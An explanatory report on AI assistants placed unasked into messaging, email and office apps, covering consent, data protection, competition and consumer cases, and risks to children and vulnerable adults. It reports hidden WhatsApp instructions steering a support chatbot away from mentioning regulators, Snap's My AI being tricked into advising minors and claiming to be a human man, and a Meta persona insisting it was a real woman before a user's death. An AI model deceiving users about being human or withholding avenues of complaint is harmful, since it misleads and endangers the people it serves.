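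Knodel and colleagues recommend that AI assistants in end-to-end encrypted apps generally be off by default and that users have to opt in. They add that companies need to consider how many features one agreement covers, how easily people can understand and reverse it, how a group can consent, and how to manage consent over time. Agreeing to summaries should not count as agreeing to web search or to letting others tag the assistant.

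WhatsApp meets this standard for summaries, but not for tagging or for web search in Side Chat. Group consent is the hardest part, because requiring every member to agree would let one person deny the assistant to 19 others, while accepting one member's wish lets that person decide for everyone.

### Training and advertising

Meta has to process a question to answer it, but it does not have to train a model on the question or use it to choose advertisements. Meta said in April 2025 that in the EU it would train its models on adults' public posts and comments and on their exchanges with Meta AI, but not on private messages between friends and family. This exclusion does not protect someone whose words a friend includes in a question to Meta AI, because the question is an exchange with the assistant.

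Summaries and Incognito Chat offer more protection, because the system is not supposed to keep anything that Meta could train on. NCC Group reviewed the source code for summaries and found no way to use people's data for anything other than producing summaries.

In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the content and advertisements they see. Someone who talks to Meta AI about hiking might see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation or certain other sensitive topics to choose advertisements. People could change their advertising settings, but the only way to opt out of this use of their AI chats was to not use the assistant.

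When the change took effect, it did not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, it covered chats with Meta AI in WhatsApp only if the user had linked their WhatsApp account to Meta's Accounts Center, which connects it to their Facebook or Instagram account. WhatsApp says that linking is optional and that personal messages are never used for advertising, but that promise does not cover questions to Meta AI.

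### The dispute over Gmail

The argument about Gmail is different because ordinary Gmail messages are not end-to-end encrypted, so Google's computers can already process them, for example to filter spam. The disagreement is about what else Google does with them.

In November 2025 the security company Malwarebytes reported that Google was training its AI on emails and attachments unless people turned off Gmail's "smart features", such as automatic sorting and suggested replies. Google said the report was misleading because it had not changed anyone's settings and did not use Gmail content to train its Gemini model. Malwarebytes then corrected its article.

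The same month, a Gmail user brought a proposed class action in California, *Thele v. Google*. The complaint alleges that in October 2025 Google turned Gemini on for everyone using Gmail and its chat and video services, gaining access to their private communications without consent. Access is a separate issue from training, because Google could keep its promise not to train Gemini on emails and still let Gemini read them to write summaries.

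Google's smart features are off by default in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan, so people there have to opt in. Elsewhere they are generally on until the user turns them off.

### Consent or legitimate interests

For AI training in the EU, Meta relies on its "legitimate interests" rather than consent. The company must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that people's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. Meta processes people's data unless they object, so the choice of legal ground largely determines whether training is opt-in or opt-out.

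The European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests could justify AI training in some cases. In May 2025 a German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram profiles. The court refused because its preliminary assessment was that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead regulator in the EU, did not block the training either but said it would monitor it.

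In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, that Meta could not rely on legitimate interests to show users personalised advertising without their consent. The court reasoned that people cannot reasonably expect a social network to use their data this way just because the service is free. That ruling may help explain why Meta left the EU out of its December 2025 change.

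None of these rulings concerned a person in a private group asking an assistant about someone else. The Cologne case was about material that people had chosen to make public, and its reasoning does not apply well to a conversation that members expected to be private. A relative who reads the medicine question would hardly expect it to help train a commercial model.

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. If the nephew's question shows that his aunt takes a particular medicine, Meta would need an exception to process that information, and the nephew cannot give explicit consent for her unless she has authorised him to. He is probably not breaking the GDPR himself, because it does not cover purely personal or household activities.

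The aunt would also struggle to object. She would first have to know that Meta had received the question. Webwise's *What is Meta AI in WhatsApp*, a guide from Ireland's internet safety centre, directs WhatsApp users who want to limit Meta AI to objection forms on Facebook and Instagram. It describes these forms as covering public data used for AI training.

### Hidden instructions to a support chatbot

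People who think a company has mishandled their data can complain to a data protection authority, and many would ask the company's support service how. In October 2026 it emerged that WhatsApp had instructed its support chatbot not to recommend such complaints to some users.

*WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) reports that Redact, a company that sells software for deleting personal data, found instructions for a chatbot in the code of WhatsApp's help pages, where ordinary readers could not see them. Redact checked all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 blocks of hidden text on 80 of them. Most were harmless, such as notes that pointed the chatbot to the right page.

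Two instructions were more serious. One covered people who could not delete their account because they had lost their phone or number. The chatbot was to explain that WhatsApp would delete the account automatically, generally after 120 days of inactivity, or 365 in the United States. It was also told: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The other instruction barred the chatbot from referring to privacy laws such as the GDPR when a user mentioned a lawyer, lawsuit or court, even if the user raised those laws first.

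WhatsApp told WIRED that the instructions were for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. It said it did not want the chatbot to offer legal advice. By 18 October, the hidden text was gone from all 80 pages.

The bug explains how the instructions became visible, but not why WhatsApp wrote them. WhatsApp's reason is fair for the second instruction, since a chatbot could easily misstate the law, and WhatsApp also instructed it in the same text to refer users to a qualified lawyer. The reason is much weaker for the first instruction, because telling someone that a regulator exists is not legal advice, and WhatsApp tells users in its European privacy policy that they can complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission.

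The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) notes that Redact read the instructions but not the chatbot's answers, so nobody outside WhatsApp knows whether the chatbot followed them. Redact has a commercial interest in the subject, but copies of the help pages in the Internet Archive confirm that the instructions were there.

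## Can competition and consumer law give users a choice?

Data protection law covers what Meta does with people's words, but competition and consumer law determine whether WhatsApp may come with an assistant that nobody can remove. Competition authorities in Italy and the EU have acted against Meta over its assistant, and consumer regulators in Australia and the United Kingdom have pursued Microsoft over Copilot. By December 2026 the cases against Meta had reopened WhatsApp in Europe to rival assistants but had not led to an off switch for Meta AI.

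### The test for tying

EU law lets a company be dominant but forbids it from abusing that position, under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. One recognised abuse is tying, in which a dominant company supplies a product that customers need only together with a second one. The blog post on Meta AI from Wolters Kluwer lists four things an authority must show:

- The company is dominant in the market for the product that customers need.
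- The two products are separate.
- Customers cannot get the first without the second, an element often called coercion.
- The tying is capable of shutting out competitors.

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, has gone furthest in applying these ideas to WhatsApp. As evidence of dominance, its opening decision of July 2025 (AGCM, 2025) cites figures showing that about 90% of Italians use WhatsApp each month. Telegram, the largest rival, reaches 47.2%, slightly less than Meta's Messenger. The authority reasoned that a free product like WhatsApp can still have a market and a dominant supplier.

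The authority found that WhatsApp and Meta AI are separate products because people use WhatsApp to reach each other and Meta AI to get answers, and because the two run on different technology. Meta also offers Meta AI on a separate website. It could become harder to prove that the products are separate if every messaging app came with an assistant and people began to expect one.

Coercion is more contentious, since nobody has to use Meta AI. But users could not remove the icon or the search bar prompt. Someone who preferred ChatGPT could add it as a contact, but Meta AI would still be more prominent on the screen. The Commission's earlier decision on Facebook Marketplace supports the Italian view, because it held that coercion is possible without forced use.

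Harm to competition is the hardest element. According to DLA Piper's *Antitrust Bites* (2025), the Italian theory is that Meta could immediately turn more than 120 million European WhatsApp users into potential users of its assistant. Their questions would help train the model, its answers would become more personal, and they would have less reason to try a competitor.

Research on defaults makes it plausible that tying an assistant to a popular app could exclude competitors, but evidence from the United States gives some reason for doubt. When Pew surveyed Americans in February 2026, Meta AI had been in Meta's apps there for almost two years, yet far more people in every age group used ChatGPT than Meta AI. This suggests that a button in a popular app is not enough to make an assistant the market leader. A tying claim could still succeed, because an authority has to show only that tying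 is capable of excluding competitors, and smaller companies may be more vulnerable than OpenAI.

### Italy's case against Meta

The Italian competition authority (AGCM) announced case A576 on 30 July 2025, a day after it inspected the offices of Meta's Italian subsidiary. In *The Italian Competition Authority launches investigation into Meta* (2025), it objected that Meta had pre-installed its AI assistant "without any prior request from users". The authority suspected Meta of steering its customers into a new market by "imposing" the service on them instead of competing on merit. It also worried that people could become "locked in", since the assistant seemed to give more useful answers as it learned about them.

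In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of its WhatsApp Business tools, which let companies connect their own systems to the app. OpenAI and others had used these tools to offer assistants inside WhatsApp. The new terms banned any company whose main service there was a general-purpose AI assistant. The ban applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to existing assistants. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers.

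The authority extended its case to cover the ban on 25 November. AGCM (2025) named Copilot, ChatGPT, Perplexity and a smaller assistant, Luzia, among the services already on WhatsApp. It argued that users left with only Meta AI would get used to it, and that status quo bias, the tendency to stay with what one knows, would then keep them from switching. Meta had meanwhile made the assistant harder to avoid by adding an "Ask" button to the search bar and an "Ask Meta AI" option to the screen for forwarding a message.

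The authority considered two emergency measures. One would have suspended the ban on rivals, and the other would have stopped Meta from making its assistant more prominent in WhatsApp in ways that disadvantaged competitors. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* supported both, on the grounds that the harm to competition was already under way.

The order announced on 24 December in AGCM's *Meta AI* (2025) dealt only with the ban. The other proposal mattered more for users who resented the assistant. It might have blocked later additions, such as the Side Chat panel, though it would not have removed the blue circle.

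Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed" and said it would appeal, according to RTTNews' *Italy orders Meta to suspend WhatsApp policy blocking third party AI chatbots*. The company argued that it had never meant the business tools for distributing chatbots, and that people could reach rival assistants through those assistants' own apps and websites.

Italy then dropped the case without deciding whether Meta had tied its assistant to WhatsApp. *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* (Armellini, 2026) reports that the authority closed its investigation on 8 June because the European Commission had extended its own to Italy. *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (MLex, 2026) explains that the national authority had lost jurisdiction.

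### The European Commission's case

The Commission opened its investigation on 4 December 2025, initially excluding Italy because the Italian authority was already working on the matter there. On 9 February 2026 it told Meta that its ban on rival assistants appeared to break competition law. Meta replied on 2 March and readmitted rivals for a fee on 4 March. On 15 April the Commission said that the fee had the same effect as the ban and extended the case to Italy (Torbidoni, 2026, *The EU calls on Meta to reinstate third-party AI assistants on WhatsApp*). In May, Meta offered rivals one free month (Morningstar, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*).

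On 9 June 2026 the European Commission gave Meta five working days to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp free of charge, on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025 (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Interim measures are temporary orders that apply while an investigation continues. To impose them, the Commission had to find an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover, which would be about €15 billion based on its 2024 turnover of €152 billion. Further penalties could add about €21 million a day.

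The Commission rarely uses this power. Its competition chief, Ribera (2026), said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the Commission had last used it in 2019. She argued that competition authorities had sometimes acted too late in earlier technology markets, after one company was entrenched. The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case, or until June 2029 at the latest.

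The main disagreement now is about money. According to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), Meta said the Commission had decided that OpenAI and other very large companies could use a paid product for free, and called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". Meta has a point, because a furniture shop may pay to message its customers while OpenAI does not.

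Case law also partly supports Meta. In a dispute over Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars, the EU's Court of Justice and then Italy's highest administrative court held that a dominant company that builds a platform for other companies' products must generally open it to them. DLA Piper notes that the owner can refuse if access would be insecure or technically impossible, and can ask for a "fair and proportionate contribution". Meta may therefore be entitled to charge for access.

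The Commission responds that Meta's fee was not of that kind. Ribera said the fee was too high for rivals to sustain and that the order only returns Meta to its earlier practice. That is a reasonable basis for a temporary measure, but it leaves open whether Meta could charge a lower fee in the long run.

The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. It had rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fee restored real access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The first argument could matter again in the main case, because ChatGPT plainly reaches many people without WhatsApp. Under the Android Auto rule, however, it is enough that access makes a rival's product more attractive to consumers, and the rival does not have to prove that access is indispensable.

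Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. Ferrari and Hirst (2026), in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, describe the appeal as a test of the Commission's rarely used power. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Meta must comply in the meantime unless the court orders otherwise.

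### What WhatsApp users gained

European WhatsApp users can again chat with rival assistants in the app, if the companies behind them choose to offer them there. Users have to find a rival assistant and start a chat with it, as they would with any business, while Meta AI remains available through the blue circle and the search bar. Ribera said the order preserved people's choice of assistant "without that decision being made for them", but Meta still chose which assistant is present from the start.

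The table compares what the interim order provides with what an authority could require if it found that Meta had tied its assistant to WhatsApp.

| What a European user might want | Under the interim order | After a finding of tying |
|---|---|---|
| To chat with a rival assistant in WhatsApp | Yes, if the rival offers one | Yes, if the rival offers one |
| To have a rival answer from the blue circle | No | A possible remedy |
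| To remove the blue circle | No | A possible remedy |
| To stop others tagging Meta AI in a group | No change; Advanced Chat Privacy already does this | Unlikely |

A Wolters Kluwer post suggests two possible remedies. Meta could let users opt out of the assistant and still use WhatsApp, which would remove the element of coercion. It could also let people choose which company's assistant answers when they tap the button or type in the search bar. Rivals might hesitate to agree if Meta could read the conversations and learn from them, so the post suggests protecting those chats with end-to-end encryption.

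An off switch would satisfy a user who wants no assistant, but it might do little for competition. Few people change a default, so most would keep Meta AI, and those who removed it would not necessarily use a competitor. Letting users choose between assistants would help rivals more, but it would still leave an assistant in the app. Rivals don't lose a customer when someone who wants no assistant is given one, so a competition authority may have little reason to put that person's wishes first.

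It is also unclear whether anyone is still investigating pre-installation. The Commission's June announcement describes a case about Meta's treatment of rival assistants and does not mention the blue circle. It says the investigation continues on "all parts of the case", which may allow it to cover the Italian complaint. If the Commission does not take up that complaint, the only official inquiry into whether Meta could impose its assistant on WhatsApp users will have ended for jurisdictional reasons.

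### Microsoft and the plan without Copilot

Consumer law applies to companies whether or not they dominate a market. It forbids them from misleading or unfairly pressuring their customers, so a regulator can act against a company for the way it presents an AI feature without first defining a market.

On 27 October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in the Federal Court. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft told about 2.7 million people with automatically renewing Microsoft 365 subscriptions that they must accept Copilot and pay more, or cancel. The ACCC alleges that this was false or misleading because subscribers could also have moved to a "Classic" plan, which kept the old features without Copilot at a lower price.

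*Microsoft tricked customers into paying higher for AI, ACCC alleges* (Neilson, 2025) reports that the annual price of a Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159, or 46%, and the price of a Family plan from A$139 to A$179, or 29%. Gina Cass-Gottlieb, who chairs the ACCC, told Verdict that Microsoft had deliberately concealed the cheaper Classic plans until people began to cancel. She said that cancelling is not an easy decision, because many people depend on Office and have few substitutes. A subscriber who trusted Microsoft's emails and wanted to keep Word would therefore never have reached the screen that offered the Classic plan.

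Microsoft later told customers they could do nothing and stay on their current plan, or switch to Classic and get a refund, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. Customers should have had this information a year earlier. The more expensive plan also remained the default, so anyone who ignored the message kept paying for Copilot.

The regulator wants penalties, an injunction and redress for customers. JURIST's *Australia Competition and Consumer Commission sues Microsoft for misleading consumers* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at A$50 million or three times the benefit the company obtained. If, for example, a quarter of the 2.7 million subscribers would have chosen Classic, Microsoft would have gained A$27 million in a year at A$40 each, and three times that is A$81 million. The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December 2026,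 so the allegations remain unproven.

In July 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority began investigating whether Microsoft had misled British customers in a similar way (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). The authority had not announced a finding by early December either.

Even if the Australian regulator wins, the case will not establish a right to software without AI. The regulator alleges that Microsoft hid its Classic plans, which existed only because Microsoft had decided to sell them. According to Verdict, the regulator has warned that Microsoft controls its plans and prices and could change them at any time. If Microsoft withdrew the Classic plans and said so plainly, the complaint would no longer apply.

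This sort of claim would be harder to make against WhatsApp, which has told users that they cannot turn Meta AI off and charges them nothing. A regulator could argue that calling Meta AI "optional" misleads people, but WhatsApp would reply that the word refers to using the assistant, which is indeed optional.

It is also hard to treat bundling as unlawful pressure. In November 2025, in a ruling summarised by DLA Piper, Italy's highest administrative court upheld a lower court's decision to annul a penalty against a bank that had sold insurance alongside mortgages. The court required evidence of a real ability to coerce customers, and found that the bank had shown them comparable alternatives. WhatsApp offers no alternative, but a user who ignores a free AI button loses much less than a borrower who buys unwanted insurance.

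Consumer law can do more where a company asks for agreement. The same Italian authority had objected to the way Google asked people to let it combine their data across its services. Google agreed to list the services involved, explain what consenting would mean, make clear that people could limit their consent to some of the services, and tell them that most features would keep working if they refused. Similar commitments for an embedded assistant would come close to the specific, informed consent that data protection authorities describe, but they would apply only if a company chose to ask.

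### Is it just a better product?

Companies have long improved software by adding features that people used to get separately. Phones now include cameras and maps, and word processors include spelling checkers. On one view, Meta AI is another such addition, free to use and easy to ignore. Wolters Kluwer notes that some commentators see it as an efficiency gain made possible by Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014. Companies might build fewer new features if each one needed an off switch or had to be open to competitors.

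This is a good argument for letting Meta put an assistant in WhatsApp, but a weaker one for making it impossible to remove, because people who like the assistant would lose nothing if others could hide it.

The argument hardly applies to the ban on rivals. In December 2025 a WhatsApp user in Germany could use either Meta AI or ChatGPT. After 15 January only Meta AI remained, and the ban had not improved it. If technical strain had been the real reason, a traffic limit or a modest fee might have dealt with it. The Commission did not accept that strain justified excluding rivals.

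In Microsoft's case, customers could have tested the improvement argument themselves. Some may well think Copilot is worth an extra A$50 a year. If the renewal email had shown the two plans side by side, customers' choices would have indicated how many did.

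## Which users are most at risk from an assistant they did not ask for?

The usual test in consumer law is how an average customer would understand a company's message, but many people who find an assistant in an app they already use are children, have a condition that affects their judgement, are in a mental health crisis, or have hardly used AI before. The evidence is best for children, because regulators in Britain and the United States have investigated Snapchat's My AI. For adults, it comes mainly from one death that journalists documented closely and from estimates about a standalone chatbot.

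### Teenagers who use chatbots

In a Pew survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, 64% used AI chatbots and about three in ten used them every day (Faverio and Sidoti, *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, 2025). ChatGPT was the most used (59%), followed by Gemini (23%), Meta AI (20%) and Copilot (14%). Only 9% used Character.ai, an app for talking to AI characters.

Teenagers who use ChatGPT and those who use Meta AI differ in household income. The table shows the share of teenagers in each income group who use each of three chatbots and Facebook, one of the apps that contain Meta AI.

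| Household income | ChatGPT | Meta AI | Character.ai | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 48% | 23% | 15% | 46% |
| $30,000 to $74,999 | 53% | 25% | 13% | 39% |
| $75,000 or more | 62% | 18% | 7% | 27% |

Among teenagers, ChatGPT use rises with household income, while Meta AI use appears about equal at every income level, since Pew does not single out the small differences as meaningful. This partly supports Meta's claim that building AI into familiar apps brings it to people who would otherwise miss it. It also means that poorer teenagers rely more on Meta's safeguards. Meta AI reaches about 41% of teenage chatbot users in the poorest households and 27% in the richest, if everyone who reported using Meta AI also reported using a chatbot.

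Pew did not ask about Snapchat's My AI, although 55% of American teenagers use Snapchat and 46% open it every day. The survey question gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai as examples of chatbots. Teenagers who talk only to My AI may therefore have answered no, which would make the 64% slightly too low.

Most teenagers use chatbots for information, schoolwork or fun, but some use them in more personal ways. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that 16% of teenagers have had casual conversations with a chatbot. It also reports that 12%, or about one in five teenage chatbot users, have sought emotional support or advice from one. The figures do not show which chatbot they confided in.

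Only about half of parents say their teenager uses chatbots, so more than one teenager in ten must be using one without a parent reporting it. Parental controls help only if parents know the assistant is there. A parent may notice a new ChatGPT icon on a child's phone, but no new icon appears when an assistant is added to Instagram.

### The British inquiry into My AI

Snap first considered a generative AI feature in January 2023 and released My AI to paying UK subscribers on 27 February. It dated its first assessment of the risks to people's data three days earlier, according to the *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. UK law requires such an assessment before a company processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

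Snap gave the bot to all its UK users on 19 April and met ICO officials the next day. Snap turned down their informal request to see the assessment, saying it was still updating the document, and handed it over only after a formal demand in May.

The first four versions of the assessment recorded that a high risk to users aged 13 to 17 remained even after Snap's safeguards. A company that reaches that conclusion must consult the regulator before it starts processing the data. Snap had not done so. It said it had judged the risk to be medium and had repeated a clerical error in all four versions. A senior executive supported this explanation with a signed statement, and the ICO accepted it despite finding some inconsistency in Snap's account.

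In October 2023 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of its My AI chatbot, particularly to children (*UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023). The proposed order would have barred Snap from processing the data of its UK users, who numbered 21 million a month in May 2023, for My AI until it produced a proper assessment. Snap submitted a much fuller assessment in November, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without an order.

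The outcome is little evidence of whether My AI was safe for children, because the ICO judged whether Snap had assessed the risks properly and said that it made no findings about Snap's wider use of data. But the case showed that a regulator can make a company think harder about children, even after a release. In its fifth assessment, Snap acknowledged that teenagers might share too much with My AI or rely on it too heavily for emotional support, which could leave them isolated or lonely. Snap also listed as a risk that people without a subscription could not remove the bot from the top of their chats, and might wrongly assume that it was processing their data even if they never used it.

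The ICO's decision also contains rare figures on how My AI's audience changed when it went from optional to default. In the seven weeks when only subscribers had My AI, about 35.5% of its daily UK users were aged 13 to 17. Teenagers made up about 25.5% of daily subscribers in March 2023, so a teenage subscriber was roughly 1.6 times as likely as an adult one to use the bot on a given day.

After Snap gave the bot to everyone, teenagers made up about 13% of its monthly users, close to their 14.5% share of all daily Snapchat users a year later. Daily and monthly counts are not strictly comparable, but the change is consistent with the subscribers' version attracting the keenest users, many of them teenagers, and the universal version taking on the age mix of the app. The number of teenagers using the bot could still have risen sharply, because many more people now had it. The ICO redacted the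 totals that would show whether it did.

### American cases against Snap

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, referred a complaint about Snap's My AI to the Justice Department. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) refers to "risks and harms to young users" and says the inquiry grew out of a check on Snap's compliance with a 2014 settlement. The FTC had found "reason to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or about to, which is the threshold for bringing a case, not a verdict.

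Two commissioners published statements opposing the referral, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025). One of them, Andrew Ferguson, argued in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that the complaint was based on a misreading of the FTC's main statute and conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He became the FTC's chairman four days later. As of early December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have filed the complaint. The complaint's text remains secret, so outsiders cannot weigh the evidence.

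The FTC continued to look into the subject under Ferguson, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Snap and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children. The order was part of a study and did not allege that any company had broken the law.

Two states have sued Snap, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2025) announced the first lawsuit on 30 June 2025. Most of it concerns drug sales, sextortion (blackmail over sexual images) and design features that allegedly keep children hooked, but it also includes claims about My AI. According to News From The States, an unredacted version of the complaint quotes senior engineering managers at Snap who called My AI's release "reckless" because of insufficient testing. Employees had warned that the bot "can be tricked into saying just about anything". Snap filed a federal lawsuit to stop Utah's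 enforcement, but a judge dismissed it in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement*, 2026), so the state's case can continue.

West Virginia sued Snap on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026) summarises the allegations, which no court has tested. The complaint relies partly on tests that The Washington Post reported. In those tests, My AI advised a tester posing as a 15-year-old on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana, and gave romantic advice to a tester who said she was 12 and planned to meet a 31-year-old man. In other reported tests, it denied being AI and claimed to be a 25-year-old man who wanted to meet a tester posing as a 13-year-old.

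Such tests show that the bot could give dangerous answers, but not how often real children received them. Testers look for failures, and Snap may have fixed some of these since 2023. If Utah has quoted Snap's employees fairly, their comments are stronger evidence, but for a different claim, that Snap knew about the weakness when it put the bot in every account.

West Virginia also alleges that My AI could use a child's location even in Ghost Mode, the setting that hides a user's location from friends. Snap told the ICO that the bot receives only a user's city or region, and only if the user has given Snapchat access to their location. Both accounts could be true. Ghost Mode controls what friends see, but a child who turns it on may well believe that nobody can see where they are.

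The case is mostly about other dangers on Snapchat. The attorney general cites the deaths of two children, which followed contact with human predators, not conversations with My AI.

### What Meta allowed its chatbots to tell children

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out what Meta AI and the company's other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could say. It allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to describe a child's attractiveness, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

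Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were wrong and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. It also acknowledged enforcing its policies inconsistently.

The document does not show how often children had such conversations. It is still more troubling than a failed test, because Meta's staff had written these examples down as acceptable. When a tester tricks a chatbot into a bad answer, the company can say that it did not intend the result.

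Meta changed its products for teenagers in several steps:

- **August 2025.** It said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers and to avoid romantic conversations with them. It also limited which AI characters they could use.
- **October 2025.** It announced controls that would let parents block their teenager's private chats with AI characters and see the topics their teenager discussed with AI. Meta AI itself would stay available, with protections for teenagers on by default.
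- **January 2026.** It announced that it would stop teenagers from using AI characters until a new version was ready. The pause also applied to people who claimed to be adults but whom its age-prediction system suspected of being teenagers.

WhatsApp followed in September 2026 with the extra restrictions on Meta AI that parents can now set in teenagers' accounts.

Meta restricted AI characters, which imitate people, far more than the general assistant. That makes sense if romance and emotional attachment are the main dangers. But it does not address unrequested placement, because the assistant remained in teenagers' apps and a parent had to act to restrict it.

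A much larger settlement may also affect teenagers' use of the assistant. Fifty-one attorneys general agreed on 26 August 2026 to settle a lawsuit alleging that Meta designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children, the California Attorney General announced. According to TechBuzz News (2026), Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion, introduce age verification with annual outside audits, limit teenagers to two hours a day by default and block access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta (2026) says teenagers cannot turn off the time limits. The court still has to approve the agreement.

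None of the terms TechBuzz News lists is specifically about AI chatbots. But keeping teenagers off Instagram at 2 a.m. would also keep them from using the assistant inside it. Age verification would also help Meta identify which of its assistant's users are children.

### EU guidelines on chatbots for minors

The European Commission has rejected automatic activation for children. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), online platforms that minors can use should not activate AI chatbots automatically or encourage minors to use them. A minor is anyone under 18. The Commission also expects platforms to:

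- assess the risks to minors before offering them an AI feature
- avoid displaying chatbots prominently, suggesting them as contacts or grouping them with a minor's friends
- make AI features easy to turn off, and let both minors and their guardians opt out of chatbots
- warn minors throughout the conversation, in language a child can follow, that the AI differs from a person and can be wrong
- avoid using AI features to steer minors towards purchases

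The recommendations make better sense together if the chatbot is off by default and the list's mention of opting out means that a child who has turned it on can easily turn it off again. Read alone, that mention might suggest that a platform could leave the chatbot on until a child objects. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission explains that defaults matter because most users never change them.

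My AI's original place at the top of every chat list would have conflicted with several of these recommendations. Letting free users clear it brought Snapchat closer to the guidelines, but children still had to remove it themselves. Snap also told the ICO that when a user's question suggests they want to buy something, Microsoft generates an advertisement that appears inside the bot's reply, and that these advertisements did not depend on profiling the user. Showing one to a 15-year-old would still be hard to reconcile with the guidelines.

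The guidelines are not binding in themselves. They describe how the Commission will interpret Article 28(1) of the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures for minors' privacy, safety and security. A company could argue that other safeguards protect children equally well, and only the Court of Justice can decide what the law means. But the Commission has said it will use the guidelines as a benchmark, so a platform that switches a chatbot on for every teenager would have to justify that choice.

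They are also least likely to cover the assistant in WhatsApp's chat list, which started the dispute. Private messaging is outside the definition of an online platform, so Meta could argue that Article 28 does not apply there. That would be harder to argue for Facebook's search bar or the panels under public posts.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. In March 2025 he set out for New York to meet "Big sis Billie", an AI persona created by Meta that he knew from Facebook Messenger. He fell on the way, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. Reuters published the story that August, drawing on his family's account and the messages.

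Reuters reported that the persona flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address. Nobody knows how he first came across it. His first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error, and the chatbot replied as if he had started a conversation.

The chat showed the letters "AI" under the persona's name and a notice at the top stating that AI had generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed the notice off the screen. A blue tick, which Meta uses to show that an account is authentic, appeared next to the profile picture. A healthy adult might have worked out from these signals that the persona was AI, but someone with impaired judgement had to weigh small print against the chatbot's repeated claims to be real.

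According to Reuters, Meta's internal rules placed no restriction on chatbots telling users that they were real people or suggesting a meeting. Reuters also reported that the persona was still flirting with users four months after the death. Meta declined to comment on the death.

Meta designed the persona in this case to be intimate, so the case is weak evidence about general assistants that answer questions. It is better evidence about the risk of putting a chatbot where people talk to friends and relatives. On Messenger, a stray letter was enough to start a conversation with one. People who have to find an app, install it and choose a character have several more chances to realise they are dealing with a machine, and so do their relatives.

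A better notice might not have saved him, because he had difficulty weighing the information. The European Commission expects chatbots to say that they are AI whenever someone asks, which would at least have prevented the false assurances. A setting that let a relative block AI personas in his account, similar to the controls Meta later announced for parents, could have helped more. But it would raise its own consent problem, since a son or daughter would be deciding what an adult may use. It would be easiest to justify if the person had agreed to it in advance or already relied on relatives to manage their affairs.

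### Adults with little experience of AI

Wongbandue's impairment made him unusually vulnerable, but healthy adults who have never used a chatbot may also misjudge one. Experience did not reliably help people detect AI in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, but it may matter more for knowing what to expect from a chatbot once they know they are talking to one. Someone who has used ChatGPT for a year has probably caught it in a few mistakes, while someone whose first chatbot appears in Facebook's search bar may judge it as they would a search engine or an encyclopaedia.

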